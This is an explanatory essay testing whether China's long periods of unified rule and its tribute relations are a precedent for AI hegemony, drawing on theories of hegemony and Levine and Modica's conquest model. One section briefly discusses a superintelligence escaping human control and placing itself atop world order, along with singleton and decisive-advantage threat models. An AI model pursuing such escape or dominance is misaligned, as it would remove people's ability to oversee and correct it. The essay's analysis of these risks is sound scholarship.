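# Is China's rise a case of a single dominant hegemon, and what does it imply for AI hegemony?

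## What a hegemon is and what China's case is meant to show

A hegemon is a state or other actor that dominates all others in a region or the world and can set the rules they live by. The word comes from the Greek for "leader", and in the fifth century BC Sparta was the hegemon of a league of Peloponnesian cities. Modern scholars apply the term most often to nineteenth-century Britain and to the United States since 1945. China is cited as both a past case and a possible future one. A single court ruled it for long stretches of the past two thousand years, and its economy is now second only to that of the United States at market exchange rates.

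Some writers also treat China as a precedent for AI. They reason that a large, concentrated power rose there, absorbed or outlasted its rivals and came to dominate, so one AI power could do the same. *What is value lock-in?*, a video script from the YouTube channel A Happier World based on a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, tells a version of this story about values. The state of Qin conquered China in 221 BC and suppressed the rival schools of philosophy. Its dynasty fell fifteen years later, Confucianism won out, and later dynasties embraced it until 1912. The script offers this as an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for a very long time because nothing can dislodge it, and names powerful AI as one way lock-in could happen again.

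Conclusions about hegemony depend heavily on which precedent a writer picks. The LessWrong essay *Will there be an AI hegemon* uses Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, all of which lost once their enemies had time to unite. In China's case, concentrated power prevailed, at least for long periods.

The argument from China bundles four claims:

- China is dominant: other states have to live by rules it sets.
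- It is the only dominant power: no other state is its equal, at least in its own region.
- It is homogeneous: its parts share the same goals, beliefs and ways of acting, so that its size adds up to one will.
- What holds for powers made of people also holds for AI.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each set the rules in its own bloc, so there were two dominant powers, not one. An empire can have no rivals and still have many governors who ignore the capital. The claims about China could all be right and the inference from China to AI could still be wrong, because AI does not depend on harvests and loyal magistrates, or because its rivals would also have AI. If China is a poor example, one argument for expecting an AI hegemon is gone, but AI might still produce one by a route that no state has taken.

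### China since the last dynasty

The Qing, a dynasty of Manchu conquerors from the northeast, ruled China from 1644 until a revolution replaced the last emperor with a republic in 1912. The republic rarely controlled the whole country. Warlords divided it, Japan invaded, and the Nationalist and Communist parties fought a civil war. The Communists under Mao Zedong won the mainland in 1949 and founded the People's Republic, while the Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan, which still has its own government. Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, the Great Leap Forward, led to a famine that killed tens of millions. From 1978, two years after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and his allies let farmers and firms sell for profit and invited foreign investment, but the Party kept its monopoly on political power. Xi Jinping became the Party's leader in 2012 and has since concentrated more authority in his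 own office. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

China's modern rise is less than fifty years old, and it began when the central government gave up some of its control. In 1979 the government set up a special economic zone around Shenzhen, with looser rules than the rest of the country. According to A Happier World, average yearly income there grew by a factor of two hundred over forty years, and the experiment inspired wider reforms. A Happier World uses Shenzhen to argue for letting many systems compete, a few minutes after using ancient China to show how one system wins. Chinese history can be used to support both lessons, which is a reason to be careful with either.

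### What makes a state a hegemon

Scholars agree that a hegemon stands above other states but disagree about what puts it there. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for security among states with no authority over them, say it is superior power. The American political scientist Robert Gilpin described a cycle in which a great war leaves one state on top, and that state builds an international order around its own preferences, partly by paying for things that others also want. In time, expansion costs the leading state more than it brings in, another state catches up, and a new war decides who leads next.

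John Mearsheimer, another realist, defines a hegemon more starkly in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, as the only great power in its system. In a talk on their forthcoming book, Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) define a regional hegemon as a state that can credibly threaten to defeat any neighbour, or any plausible combination of neighbours, in a conventional war, even if powers from outside the region join in. The neighbours then adjust their foreign policies to avoid punishment. On this view, the United States has met this definition in the Americas since the late nineteenth century, and no other state in modern history has met it anywhere.

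Mearsheimer counts five other great powers that made serious attempts at regional hegemony and failed: Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Stephen Walt, a realist who favours a more measured American response to China, says the same on The International Security Podcast (2025). One success in six attempts is a bad record, although six cases are too few to yield a probability. By the realists' own definition, then, China is not a regional hegemon today, and Mearsheimer and Byun want the United States to stop it from becoming one.

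Mearsheimer thinks no country can achieve global hegemony, because armies struggle to cross oceans and fight distant great powers, and nationalism makes a hostile population very hard to occupy and rule. The United States is the strongest state on Earth but still has military rivals abroad, so it does not control the world. Distance and nationalism limit conquest by human armies, but they would not necessarily stop a power that worked through software or could replace its occupying soldiers with machines.

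The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had a different idea of a hegemon. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that the world economy needs a state to supply public goods, which others can enjoy whether or not they have paid for them. This state keeps its markets open to imports, lends when nobody else will and coordinates policy in a crisis. As DeLong retells the argument in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain had become too weak for this role and the United States would not take it on. The United States in 1930 was therefore a hegemon by Mearsheimer's test, because it had no military equal in its hemisphere, but not by Kindleberger's, because it would not bear the cost of supplying these public goods.

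Another tradition emphasizes consent. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist writing in the early twentieth century, used "hegemony" for the way a ruling class keeps its position inside a society, partly by force and partly by bringing everyone else to see the existing order as natural and good for them. DeLong applies a similar idea between states, listing cultural hegemony beside the military, political and economic kinds. A country has cultural hegemony when people elsewhere treat its tastes and assumptions as common sense. DeLong's full standard is demanding. It excludes France, which was Europe's strongest military power from 1643 to 1815 and its most imitated culture, because alliances kept forming against it.

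The AI hegemon would differ under these theories. By the realist test, it would be whoever has AI that can defeat every opponent. On Kindleberger's account, it would be a supplier whose models and computing power everyone else relies on, provided that the supplier also bears the burden of keeping the system running in bad times. A company whose chatbot shaped what billions of people take for granted would have gone some way towards hegemony in Gramsci's sense, even if it owned no weapons.

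### Empires, great powers and polarity

A great power is a state strong enough to hold its own against any other, and several can exist at once. A hegemon has no equal within its system. An empire has even more control over others. The historian Paul Schroeder, in *Is the U.S. an Empire?*, defines empire as one political unit having final authority over another's vital decisions, whether it governs directly or through local rulers. He defines a hegemon as first among equals, meaning that the others remain independent but no final decision can be reached without it.

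China's history includes both hegemony and empire. Qin was a hegemon among rival kingdoms for about a century, and became an empire only when it annexed the last of them in 221 BC. Later courts governed provinces directly and also received envoys from foreign kings who ran their own countries. "China dominated" can refer to either relationship, so evidence that China ruled an empire does not show that it was a hegemon, or vice versa.

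Schroeder also claims, though the essay offers no proof, that empire has sometimes brought order where relations between states had broken down, but that attempts to replace a working system of independent states with an empire regularly ended in war and ruined the power that tried. If Schroeder is right, a success in ancient China is weak evidence of how a similar attempt would go today, since the would-be empire would face nearly two hundred recognised states.

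Political scientists classify international systems by polarity, the number of great powers in them. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar. The Cold War was bipolar. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was the only great power. Scholars now disagree about whether it still is, whether China has become a second, or whether there are several, but in none of these views is China the only great power.

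Unipolarity is weaker than hegemony, and the political scientist Nuno Monteiro distinguishes the two by control. In a unipolar world, one state has far more power than any other, but the rest still decide their own foreign policies. A hegemon can control those policies. A state can therefore have the most power and still be unable to make others obey, and whoever has the best AI might likewise be unable to rule anyone with it.

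### From superintelligence to a singleton

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Both terms describe what a system can do, not who would win a conflict.

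Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority is sufficient depends on the opposition. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also takes more than the ability to destroy, because the winner may have to be safe from every later attack too.

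Nuclear weapons show the difference between a lead and a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it neither ruled the world nor kept its monopoly. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, draws on this history in a 2025 letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang argues that because Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely, the United States would probably have to share superintelligence unless it proved decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. The definition of a hegemon leaves open whether an AI could pull far enough ahead before others caught up or joined forces, which depends on speed.

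The term for the most complete form of dominance is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would all qualify. Imperial China never came close to being a singleton, because independent powers always remained within reach of it, and two of them, the Mongols and the Manchus, conquered it.

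A singleton does not have to be homogeneous. Bostrom notes that it could contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. This weakens one part of the argument from China, because a power with deep internal divisions could still be supreme as long as something at the top settles the disputes that matter.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international bodies. This is the argument from China on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, because the last step, from several top-level powers in the world to one, has never happened.

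### Who would hold the power

"AI hegemony" means predominance gained through AI, but the term doesn't specify who would hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say that in the extreme case one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all power. A person would presumably have to rule through a state, a company or an AI system, and these three kinds of hegemon raise quite different problems.

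In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pictures the AI hegemon as a state. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in the race to build it, and that the survival of the free world depends on winning that race. Comparing this hegemon with China at least means comparing one state with another. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a state could win the race and then become unstable, because whoever controlled the AI system could overthrow the government that had funded it.

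The best-known example for a company is a rumour. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker, citing people he trusted, said Amodei expected that Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei did say that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, but he called that very different from a future with only one or a few companies. Unlike any Chinese dynasty, a company also starts out under somebody else's laws. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Kahn, 2026).

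The remaining candidate for hegemon is the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top instead. *The Polarity Problem* applies terms from international relations to this case and examines whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future. China is the weakest precedent here because every emperor had to rule through people, who could misunderstand an order, profit from it or refuse it, whereas an AI system might be able to act through copies of itself.

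## Why one state so often ruled China

One state ruled most of China for about 72% of the time between the Qin conquest in 221 BC and 2013, according to the economists Levine and Modica (2013) in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*. They counted five interregna, periods when several states competed for the same territory, which add up to about 630 of the 2,234 years.

| Years | Who ruled | Length in years |
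| --- | --- | --- |
| 221 BC–AD 8 | Qin, then early Han | 229 |
| 8–23 | Interregnum | 15 |
| 23–220 | Later Han | 197 |
| 220–589 | Interregnum | 369 |
| 589–906 | Sui, then Tang | 317 |
| 906–960 | Interregnum | 54 |
| 960–1127 | Song | 167 |
| 1127–1279 | Interregnum (Jurchen, then Mongols, in the north; Song in the south) | 152 |
| 1279–1911 | Yuan (Mongol), Ming, Qing (Manchu) | 632 |
| 1911–1949 | Interregnum | 38 |
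| 1949–2013 | People's Republic | 64 |

Levine and Modica call the periods of unity hegemonies, though in Schroeder's terms they were empires.

Some other regions were more unified than China. Levine and Modica put the share at 87% for Egypt between 2686 and 1069 BC and 84% for Persia between 550 BC and AD 651. The main exceptions are India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe, where no state ruled the whole region for more than brief periods. In a chapter for *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, edited by Bisin and Federico (2021), they combine China, India and Europe over roughly two millennia before the industrial revolution and find hegemony about 37% of the time. China is therefore well above average among the three great centres of population.

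These shares depend on the start and end dates chosen. The Egyptian and Persian counts begin and end with a unified state, which raises their shares. Levine and Modica start the Chinese count in 221 BC because decent records begin then, but that is also the year Qin unified China. If they had started in 770 BC, when the Zhou kings lost control of their vassals, China's share would be about 58%.

The Song are another doubtful case. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, no longer count them as a hegemony because they shared China with a powerful northern state from the beginning. That change alone lowers the share of time that one state ruled China from 72% to 64%. With the Song excluded, one state ruled for about half of the 1,500 years before the Mongols completed their conquest in 1279, but for 95% of the time from then until 2013.

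### A model of conquest

Levine and Modica built a model to explain why some regions were much more unified than others. In it, two societies fight over L equal units of land. Each society has a fixed amount of state power per unit, which represents its ability to win wars, and its strength is that amount multiplied by the land it holds. Outsiders with strength A0 can interfere with both societies equally. A barrier, such as a sea or a desert, lets them raid without much risk of invasion.

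At most one unit of land changes hands in any period. The chance that a society loses one depends on its force ratio:

(A0 + its own strength) ÷ (A0 + its rival's strength)

When the ratio is at or below a fixed threshold, the chance of a loss is p, which is less than one half. Above the threshold, the chance is p multiplied by ε^r, where r is the amount by which the ratio exceeds the threshold and ε (epsilon) is between 0 and 1. Levine and Modica call r the resistance. If ε is 0.5, each extra point of resistance halves the chance of a loss.

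They set the threshold high enough that even a society with all but one of the units falls below it. Once rebels have a foothold, then, land moves in either direction with equal probability. Only a society that holds every unit has any resistance, and the amount is

(A0 + L × state power per unit) ÷ A0 − threshold,

or zero if that comes out negative. A0 stands alone in the denominator because rebels without land have only the outsiders' strength behind them.

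Suppose there are ten units of land, A0 is 1, the threshold is 6 and ε is 0.5. The weaker society has a state power of 1 per unit and the stronger has 1.2. When the stronger society holds all the land, its force ratio is 13 and its resistance is 7, so its chance of losing a first unit is p/128. When the weaker society holds all the land, its resistance is 5 and its chance is p/32. In the long run, the system spends 128 times as much time under the stronger society's hegemony as in any one of the nine possible divisions of the land, and 32 times as much under the weaker society's. The two hegemonies together account for 160/169 of the time, or about 95%.

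| Strength of outsiders (A0) | Stronger society rules all | Weaker society rules all | Total time under a hegemony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 19% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 16% | 55% |
| 2.4 | 9% | 9% | 18% |

So a moderate rise in the outsiders' strength turns near-permanent unity into near-permanent division. When their strength reaches 2.4, even the stronger society has no resistance left, and a hegemony is no more likely than any particular division of the land.

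The formula in the 2013 draft gives slightly different totals of 95%, 58% and 20%, which do not change the conclusion. It counts L − 2 divided arrangements, although ten units can be split between two societies in nine ways, which is L − 1. Levine and Modica's revision of October 2013 also uses L − 2, while the chapter in Bisin and Federico's handbook has a more general model without this formula.

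The stronger society in this example comes out ahead because it is harder to dislodge once it controls every unit. It is no better at winning a war that is already under way, since each side has an even chance of taking each contested unit. Most revolts fail because rebels who take one unit out of ten have a one-in-ten chance of taking the other nine before they are left with none.

In their revision, Levine and Modica add a parameter for how well power accumulates with land. Where farmers live close together and store grain, a state with twice the land can feed twice the army in one place. Foragers who gathered that many fighters would starve, which may be why nomadic foragers did not form hegemonies. The revision also suggests that rough terrain slows war, which means a lower p and longer interregna. But a lower p lengthens hegemonies by the same factor, so in this model it cannot change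 the share of time that one state rules.

Nobody has measured the threshold or ε, and the model can fit almost any history if we choose these numbers freely. In the example above, setting A0 to about 1.32 reproduces China's 72%. The theory is useful only if independent evidence shows that outsiders were weak where and when one state ruled, and strong elsewhere.

### Why conquest favours power over welfare

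The model also implies that, over the centuries, conquest spreads the institutions that produce state power, whether or not people live well under them, because land goes to whoever has more of that power. *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013) applies this to population. Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow until people live at subsistence, but farmers at subsistence have nothing to spare for war, so a smaller and richer society next door can beat them. Conflict therefore favours societies that have a large surplus over subsistence and direct it towards state power.

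Levine and Modica describe officials who would rather spend a surplus on jewellery than on swords, but who need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery. How many swords they buy depends on exclusivity, the extent to which institutions let officials turn force into revenue. It ranges from zero, where courts and appeals block every tax collector, to one, where officials can take what they want at gunpoint. Officials choose a level of state power, the tax rate rises with that power multiplied by exclusivity, and producers then decide how hard to work.

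In a numerical example using the simplest version of the model, tax effectiveness is 4, the cost parameter is 0.2 and state power provides no public goods. Up to an exclusivity of 0.25, swords do not pay for themselves, so officials buy none and levy no tax. State power peaks at an exclusivity of 0.5, where the tax rate is 20%, producers work a quarter less than they would untaxed, and the combined welfare of producers and officials is about 31% lower. At an exclusivity of 1, the tax rate is 30%, but state power is a quarter below its peak because officials can raise plenty of money with fewer swords. Conquest therefore selects for intermediate exclusivity, which is bad for producers but less bad than unlimited plunder.

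On this account, a long-lived Chinese hegemony should have had high taxes, but it mostly did not. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, on a book by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, describes Chinese tax rates as generally low, which limited what rulers could do, and adds that a hegemonic empire periodically dampened belligerence. Levine and Modica's later work instead measures extraction by how much goes to the military elite. The evidence supports them better on that measure, since the Ming kept an army of over a million. Even so, the link between hegemony and heavy taxation is one of the weakest parts of the theory, because a ruler with no serious rival may have less reason to tax subjects heavily than a king who has to pay for wars.

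### Were China's outsiders weak?

In Levine and Modica's 2013 draft, the contrast between regions looked clear. They put Mongolia's population at 0.2% of China's, using the earliest available figure, from 1820. Scandinavia had about 5% of western Europe's population, England about 8% of continental Europe's, and Central Asia about 5% of India's. England fits the theory best because, protected by the Channel, it repeatedly intervened on the continent on the weaker side and eventually made the balance of power an explicit policy.

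In the 2022 paper, most of this contrast disappears because Levine and Modica count Manchuria, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang as part of the periphery, along with Mongolia. By their two methods, the outsiders' population was between 3.5% and 5.5% of China's in AD 1 and between 8.8% and 11% in 1000. Europe's figure for 1000 is 8.9%. By this measure, China's outsiders were about as strong as Europe's at that time, so the explanation has to rest on changes over time.

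The most important change was the Mongol conquest. Levine and Modica argue that Genghis Khan and his successors led much of Mongolia's population away to rule China, Persia, Central Asia and Russia. This emptied the steppe and weakened the outsiders, and one state ruled China from then on. Levine and Modica say they found no demographic study of Mongolia before modern times, so they infer the exodus from the size of the armies and from evidence that the soldiers and their families settled in the conquered lands.

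Their estimate for 1500 assumes that exodus. They use Japan's population as a stand-in for the periphery's, but because Japan's more than doubled between 1000 and 1500, they assume instead that the periphery's did not grow. This gives a figure of 5%. Without that assumption, the same method gives about 10%, which would make the outsiders strong in the centuries when China was most unified. The Ming were not safe from the steppe, since Mongols captured one of their emperors in battle in 1449.

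Levine and Modica test the theory on fifteen long periods in China, India and Europe. This version also covers fortifications, which they use to predict whether competing states will favour soldiers or merchants. The predictions match fourteen of the fifteen cases. But they set the cut-off between weak and strong outsiders at 5.5% because that "organizes the data well", so 5.6% counts as strong, which is a very fine distinction for population estimates that go back two thousand years. When they reclassify the doubtful cases in the least favourable way, twelve of the fifteen still fit. This is a respectable result, but it is not an independent test because the same cases helped to set the cut-off.

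Population is also a poor measure of the horsemen's military strength. The Mongols and the Manchus were few, yet each conquered the whole of China. Their dynasties account for 356 of the roughly 1,600 years of unity in the original count, so people from beyond the northern frontier established more than a fifth of China's hegemony. Levine and Modica reply that the Mongol conquerors soon became insiders while other nomads went on raiding, and they treat the Manchu conquest as an internal revolt. That may be fair about the years after each conquest, but outsiders in the two-society model only help to break up a hegemony, whereas the Mongols and the Manchus each created one.

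### Geography, the steppe and institutions

An older explanation, which Jared Diamond argued for in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, is that mountains and seas split Europe into regions that are easy to defend, while China's heartland is open. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a simulation. It divides the map into small cells, gives each its real terrain and farming potential, and lets neighbouring states fight and absorb one another. When places differ only in terrain, China tends to unify and Europe stays divided. But even without differences in terrain, a core of very productive farmland in northern China gives the same result, because whichever state holds it can outmatch the others.

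The simulation is stronger evidence than an argument from a map, because it could have failed to support the geographic explanation. Levine and Modica cite Hoffman's work to dispute that Europe's geography favours competing states more than China's does. Both sides may have their facts right, since the location of mountains can matter more than average ruggedness, and the North China Plain is large, flat and fertile. Geography explains the timing less well, because the mountains were the same in 500, when China was divided, as in 1500, when it was united.

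The steppe did change over time, and in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng give it the opposite role from Levine and Modica. They argue that China faced one severe threat, from the nomads to the north, which a single large state could meet with one army and a capital near the frontier. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which one distant centre would have handled badly. They compare the model with the record of wars, the location of capitals, tax levels and population growth. Low Chinese taxes are a problem for Levine and Modica's theory, but Ko, Koyama and Sng expect them, because a single state does not have to pay for an arms race with its neighbours.

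The two theories disagree about whether strong outsiders make unity more or less likely, so cases can help decide between them. The Sui and Tang ruled a united China for more than three centuries while the outsiders were strong. This is the only case of fifteen that Levine and Modica's model gets wrong, and it fits the steppe theory. The Song count against the steppe theory, because they faced strong northern enemies and never united the country against them. India is also a problem for the steppe theory, as Levine and Modica point out. Its invaders also came from one direction, through Afghanistan, but it stayed divided for most of its history. A threat from the steppe seems to have helped some Chinese rulers hold a large state together, but not to have been enough to create one.

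Historians and political scientists put more weight on institutions. Victoria Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European ones of 1495 to 1815. Both systems had many competing states and shifting alliances, and for a long time neither seemed likely to unify. Qin prevailed by conscripting its peasants, taxing them directly and promoting officers on merit, and by bribing and dividing the coalitions against it. European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold offices, which helped them fight the next campaign but weakened their states. If Hui is right, China's first unification resulted from Qin's policies and was not inevitable.

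Qin's dynasty collapsed within fifteen years, so its reforms alone cannot explain why China kept reuniting. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel explains this partly through institutions. After Rome fell, the new kingdoms in the west gave land to their soldiers and let the tax system decay, so later kings had few resources to rebuild an empire. The northern regimes that took over much of China after the fourth century kept counting and taxing households, and one of their successors used those resources to reunite the country in 589. Scheidel also gives weight to geography and to the nearness of the steppe. He examines several points in European history and concludes that, at most of them, a great deal would have had to change for anyone to restore the empire.

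Institutions fit the timing better than geography does, because each dynasty could inherit and improve the registers, examinations and canals of the one before. But their effect is harder to test. No one has included tax registers in a simulation with mountains and nomads, and unity may be what allows a state to count its households, rather than the result of it. The most defensible reading is that geography made unification easier in China than in Europe, and that surviving institutions made it easier to repeat.

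### Does the region assume the result?

All these comparisons treat "China" as one region. A critic could say this assumes the conclusion, since China is a single region today largely because past rulers conquered it. Levine and Modica (2022) define the core as China's present territory, whose borders come mostly from the Qing, minus Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Heilongjiang. That leaves Tibet in the core, although the Tang never governed it and a Tibetan army occupied the Tang capital in 763.

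The choice of region can greatly affect which states count as hegemons, because a boundary drawn around a successful state will have a hegemony inside it. Levine and Modica, for example, credit England with 947 years of hegemony within the island of Britain, although Scotland was an independent kingdom for most of that time.

They define a region as an area within which armies could reach and conquer one another, and India and Europe have to pass the same test. By that standard, they exclude Korea and Southeast Asia from the Chinese core because both regained their independence after Chinese conquests. This is reasonable but partly circular, since whether a place belongs to the core depends on whether China kept it after conquering it. Every lasting conquest then makes the region look more unified than it was.

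The definition of unity matters at least as much. The Chinese historian Ge Jianxiong counted the years of unity between 221 BC and the end of the Qing in 1911 by two standards. If unity means holding all the territory of the Qing at its greatest extent, China was united for 81 years. If it means roughly restoring the previous dynasty's territory and keeping peace in the central plains, the total is about 950 years, or 45% of the time. The often-repeated claim that China was nearly always one state is true only by a looser standard than either.

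China and Europe still differ under a fairer comparison, which ignores modern borders and looks at whether anyone reassembled the territory of the first great empire at each end of Eurasia. Later dynasties reassembled most of the Han empire's Chinese heartland several times, once after more than three and a half centuries of division. Nobody reassembled Rome's territory, though Justinian, Charlemagne and Napoleon each recovered a part.

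China's five successful conquests were linked, because each unification made the next one easier. Qin imposed a common script, and the Han built an official class trained in the same books, whose members expected a single emperor. Later conquerors, including the Mongols and the Manchus, took over a population that earlier dynasties had registered, taxed and taught to regard division as a temporary failure. The 72% therefore describes one long history and cannot be used as the probability that a strong state will come to rule its region.

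## How imperial China dominated its neighbours

Most foreign rulers who dealt with imperial China kept their thrones, armies and laws, but acknowledged the emperor as their superior and sent him gifts. Many writers call this arrangement the tribute system. Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, objects that no dynasty used the term, and that it became popular because it makes China look essentially different from the West. The practice did exist, though, and was strictest under the Ming, who ruled China from 1368 to 1644.

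### Seals, missions and gifts

A new foreign king asked the emperor to confirm him on the throne, a step called investiture. The emperor sent him a patent and a seal, and the king accepted a rank below the emperor's and dated his letters by the Chinese calendar. He then sent tribute missions at intervals the Chinese court set. His envoys presented local products, bowed in the prescribed way and took home gifts, while the merchants who came with them traded free of duty. The early Ming banned all other foreign trade, so a ruler could get Chinese goods legally only by sending tribute.

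The weaker side usually profited from tribute. According to *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception?* (Cha, 2011), the emperor's gifts were worth several times as much as the tribute, so the Ming tried to limit envoys' visits. They told Siam, Vietnam and Champa, a kingdom south of Vietnam, to come once every three years with no more than five envoys, but these states found reasons to come almost every year. The Ryukyu kingdom, in what is now Okinawa, relied on Chinese emigrants to write its diplomatic letters and built a trading business on its tributary privileges. In the 1470s the Ming cut its missions to one every two years, after reports that its delegates had robbed and killed people on the Chinese coast.

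In return, the emperor received a display of foreign respect, which supported his claim at home to rule everything under heaven. He also hoped for peaceful borders. Foreign kings gained trade, an advantage over rivals for the throne and sometimes military help.

Few states kept to the tribute rules for long. Xie Zhaozhi, a Chinese writer of the early seventeenth century, boasted that 1,800 barbarian states had sent their kings to the first Ming emperor. Cha points out that official Ming records list 144 tributaries, most of which sent only a few missions. Xie named just four that were careful about tribute: Korea, Ryukyu, Vietnam and one group of Mongols.

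### Ming China and Chosŏn Korea

Korea under the Chosŏn dynasty (1392–1897) was the most obedient tributary, but the relationship began with mutual suspicion. In 1388 the previous Korean court ordered the general Yi Sŏnggye to attack the Ming in Liaodong, the Chinese territory next to Korea. He turned his army around, seized power and founded Chosŏn four years later. As a usurper, he badly wanted Chinese recognition. The first Ming emperor chose the new dynasty's name from two that Yi proposed, but never invested him as king. One of Yi's sons received investiture in 1401.

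The early Ming court also complained about wrong characters and improper phrasing in letters from Chosŏn Korea. It demanded that Chosŏn punish the writers, and it detained envoys. Cha argues that the real purpose was to deter Chosŏn from taking Liaodong.

Chosŏn Korea kept its own government throughout, and its relations with the Ming improved as its court mastered Confucian ritual. Every year the Ming gave Chosŏn one copy of the royal calendar and a hundred of the ordinary one, a privilege no other tributary had. From 1450 the Ming sent well-known scholars to Korea instead of eunuchs, and the two sides held what amounted to poetry contests.

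Even so, the Ming did not trust Korea, their best tributary. They allowed Korean envoys forty days in Beijing, confined them to approved routes and lodgings, and banned the export of history books. When the envoy Hŏ Pong arranged to meet a Chinese friend there in 1574, a minor official followed him, and the friends managed only a hurried conversation.

The clearest benefit to Korea was Ming military help against Japan. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea with about 150,000 men, intending to go on and conquer China. The Ming sent armies, and the Japanese withdrew in 1598. The Ming were also defending themselves, since Korea lay on the invasion route to Beijing.

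Then the Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, before they took China. In 1637 they made the Korean king kneel before their ruler and transfer his allegiance from the Ming to them. Korean missions to Beijing continued under the Manchus' Qing dynasty, which removed the time limit on visits and let envoys mix with Chinese scholars. Educated Koreans still regarded the Manchus as barbarians, and many kept dating private documents by the last Ming emperor's reign. Korea therefore performed the same ceremonies for the Ming out of real respect and for the Qing because it had been defeated, so a list of missions cannot show why a state sent them.

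Cha concludes that Chosŏn was an exception, and suggests that the rules were often broken in 99% of tributary relationships. That figure is rhetorical, but the details support the general point. Vietnamese rulers accepted the title of king from China but called themselves emperors at home. In 1482 the Ming emperor punished an official who had exposed false reports from Vietnam, because the court cared more about keeping the border quiet than about receiving accurate reports.

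### Did the neighbours accept China's rank?

The political scientist David Kang gives the best-known argument that China's neighbours accepted their lower rank. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes the relationship between China and Vietnam as a bargain in which Vietnam acknowledged its lower rank and China held back from using its full strength. Both sides kept to this because they shared a Confucian idea of how states should behave. The first Ming emperor left his successors a list of fifteen countries not to invade, including Vietnam, Korea and Japan.

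Kang and colleagues say that without such a bargain, realists would expect China to have tried to conquer Vietnam, and Vietnam to have balanced against China by fortifying its border or finding allies. They find one attempt at conquest in four centuries, few signs that Vietnam prepared for war with China, and no Vietnamese alliance with Champa, which instead asked China for help against Vietnam.

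In *China's Hegemony*, Ji-Young Lee puts less weight on shared culture and more on politics inside the neighbouring states. Lee argues that rulers accepted or defied Chinese authority depending on which helped them more at home. This explains why a usurper like Yi Sŏnggye was so eager for investiture. It also fits Japan, where the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu took the title of king to open trade in 1401 and his son broke off relations ten years later. On Lee's account, China's hegemony depended heavily on its neighbours' cooperation, which they could withdraw.

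Feng Zhang questions whether the term "tribute system" explains anything, since scholars use it for so many different things. Zhang's book *Chinese Hegemony* (2015) describes some Chinese rulers as acting from a sense of ethical duty and others as using their rank to get what they wanted. In Zhang's account, neighbours' responses ranged from identifying with China to refusing outright.

Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War*, thinks that China dominated its neighbours mainly through power. The book examines the Song and Ming courts and finds leaders who valued military force, compared their strength with their enemies' and expanded when they could. In *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016), Wang argues that Confucian norms became the rules of the region because China had the power to back them. Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion from military texts and Ming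 policy towards the Mongols. The Ming attacked more when they were strong, and turned to walls and payments as they weakened.

Evidence from Vietnam supports both sides. In 1406, eight years after the first Ming emperor's death, his son ignored the list and sent an army of 215,000 into Vietnam. A Vietnamese prince had asked for help against a usurper, and the usurper's men had ambushed the Chinese escort taking a claimant home. But the Ming annexed the country and stayed for two decades. The rebel leader Lê Lợi defeated 100,000 Ming troops in 1427 and immediately offered to resume tribute. Kang and colleagues take the offer as evidence that both sides accepted the hierarchy. A realist could reply that Lê Lợi made it to keep a much larger neighbour from invading again.

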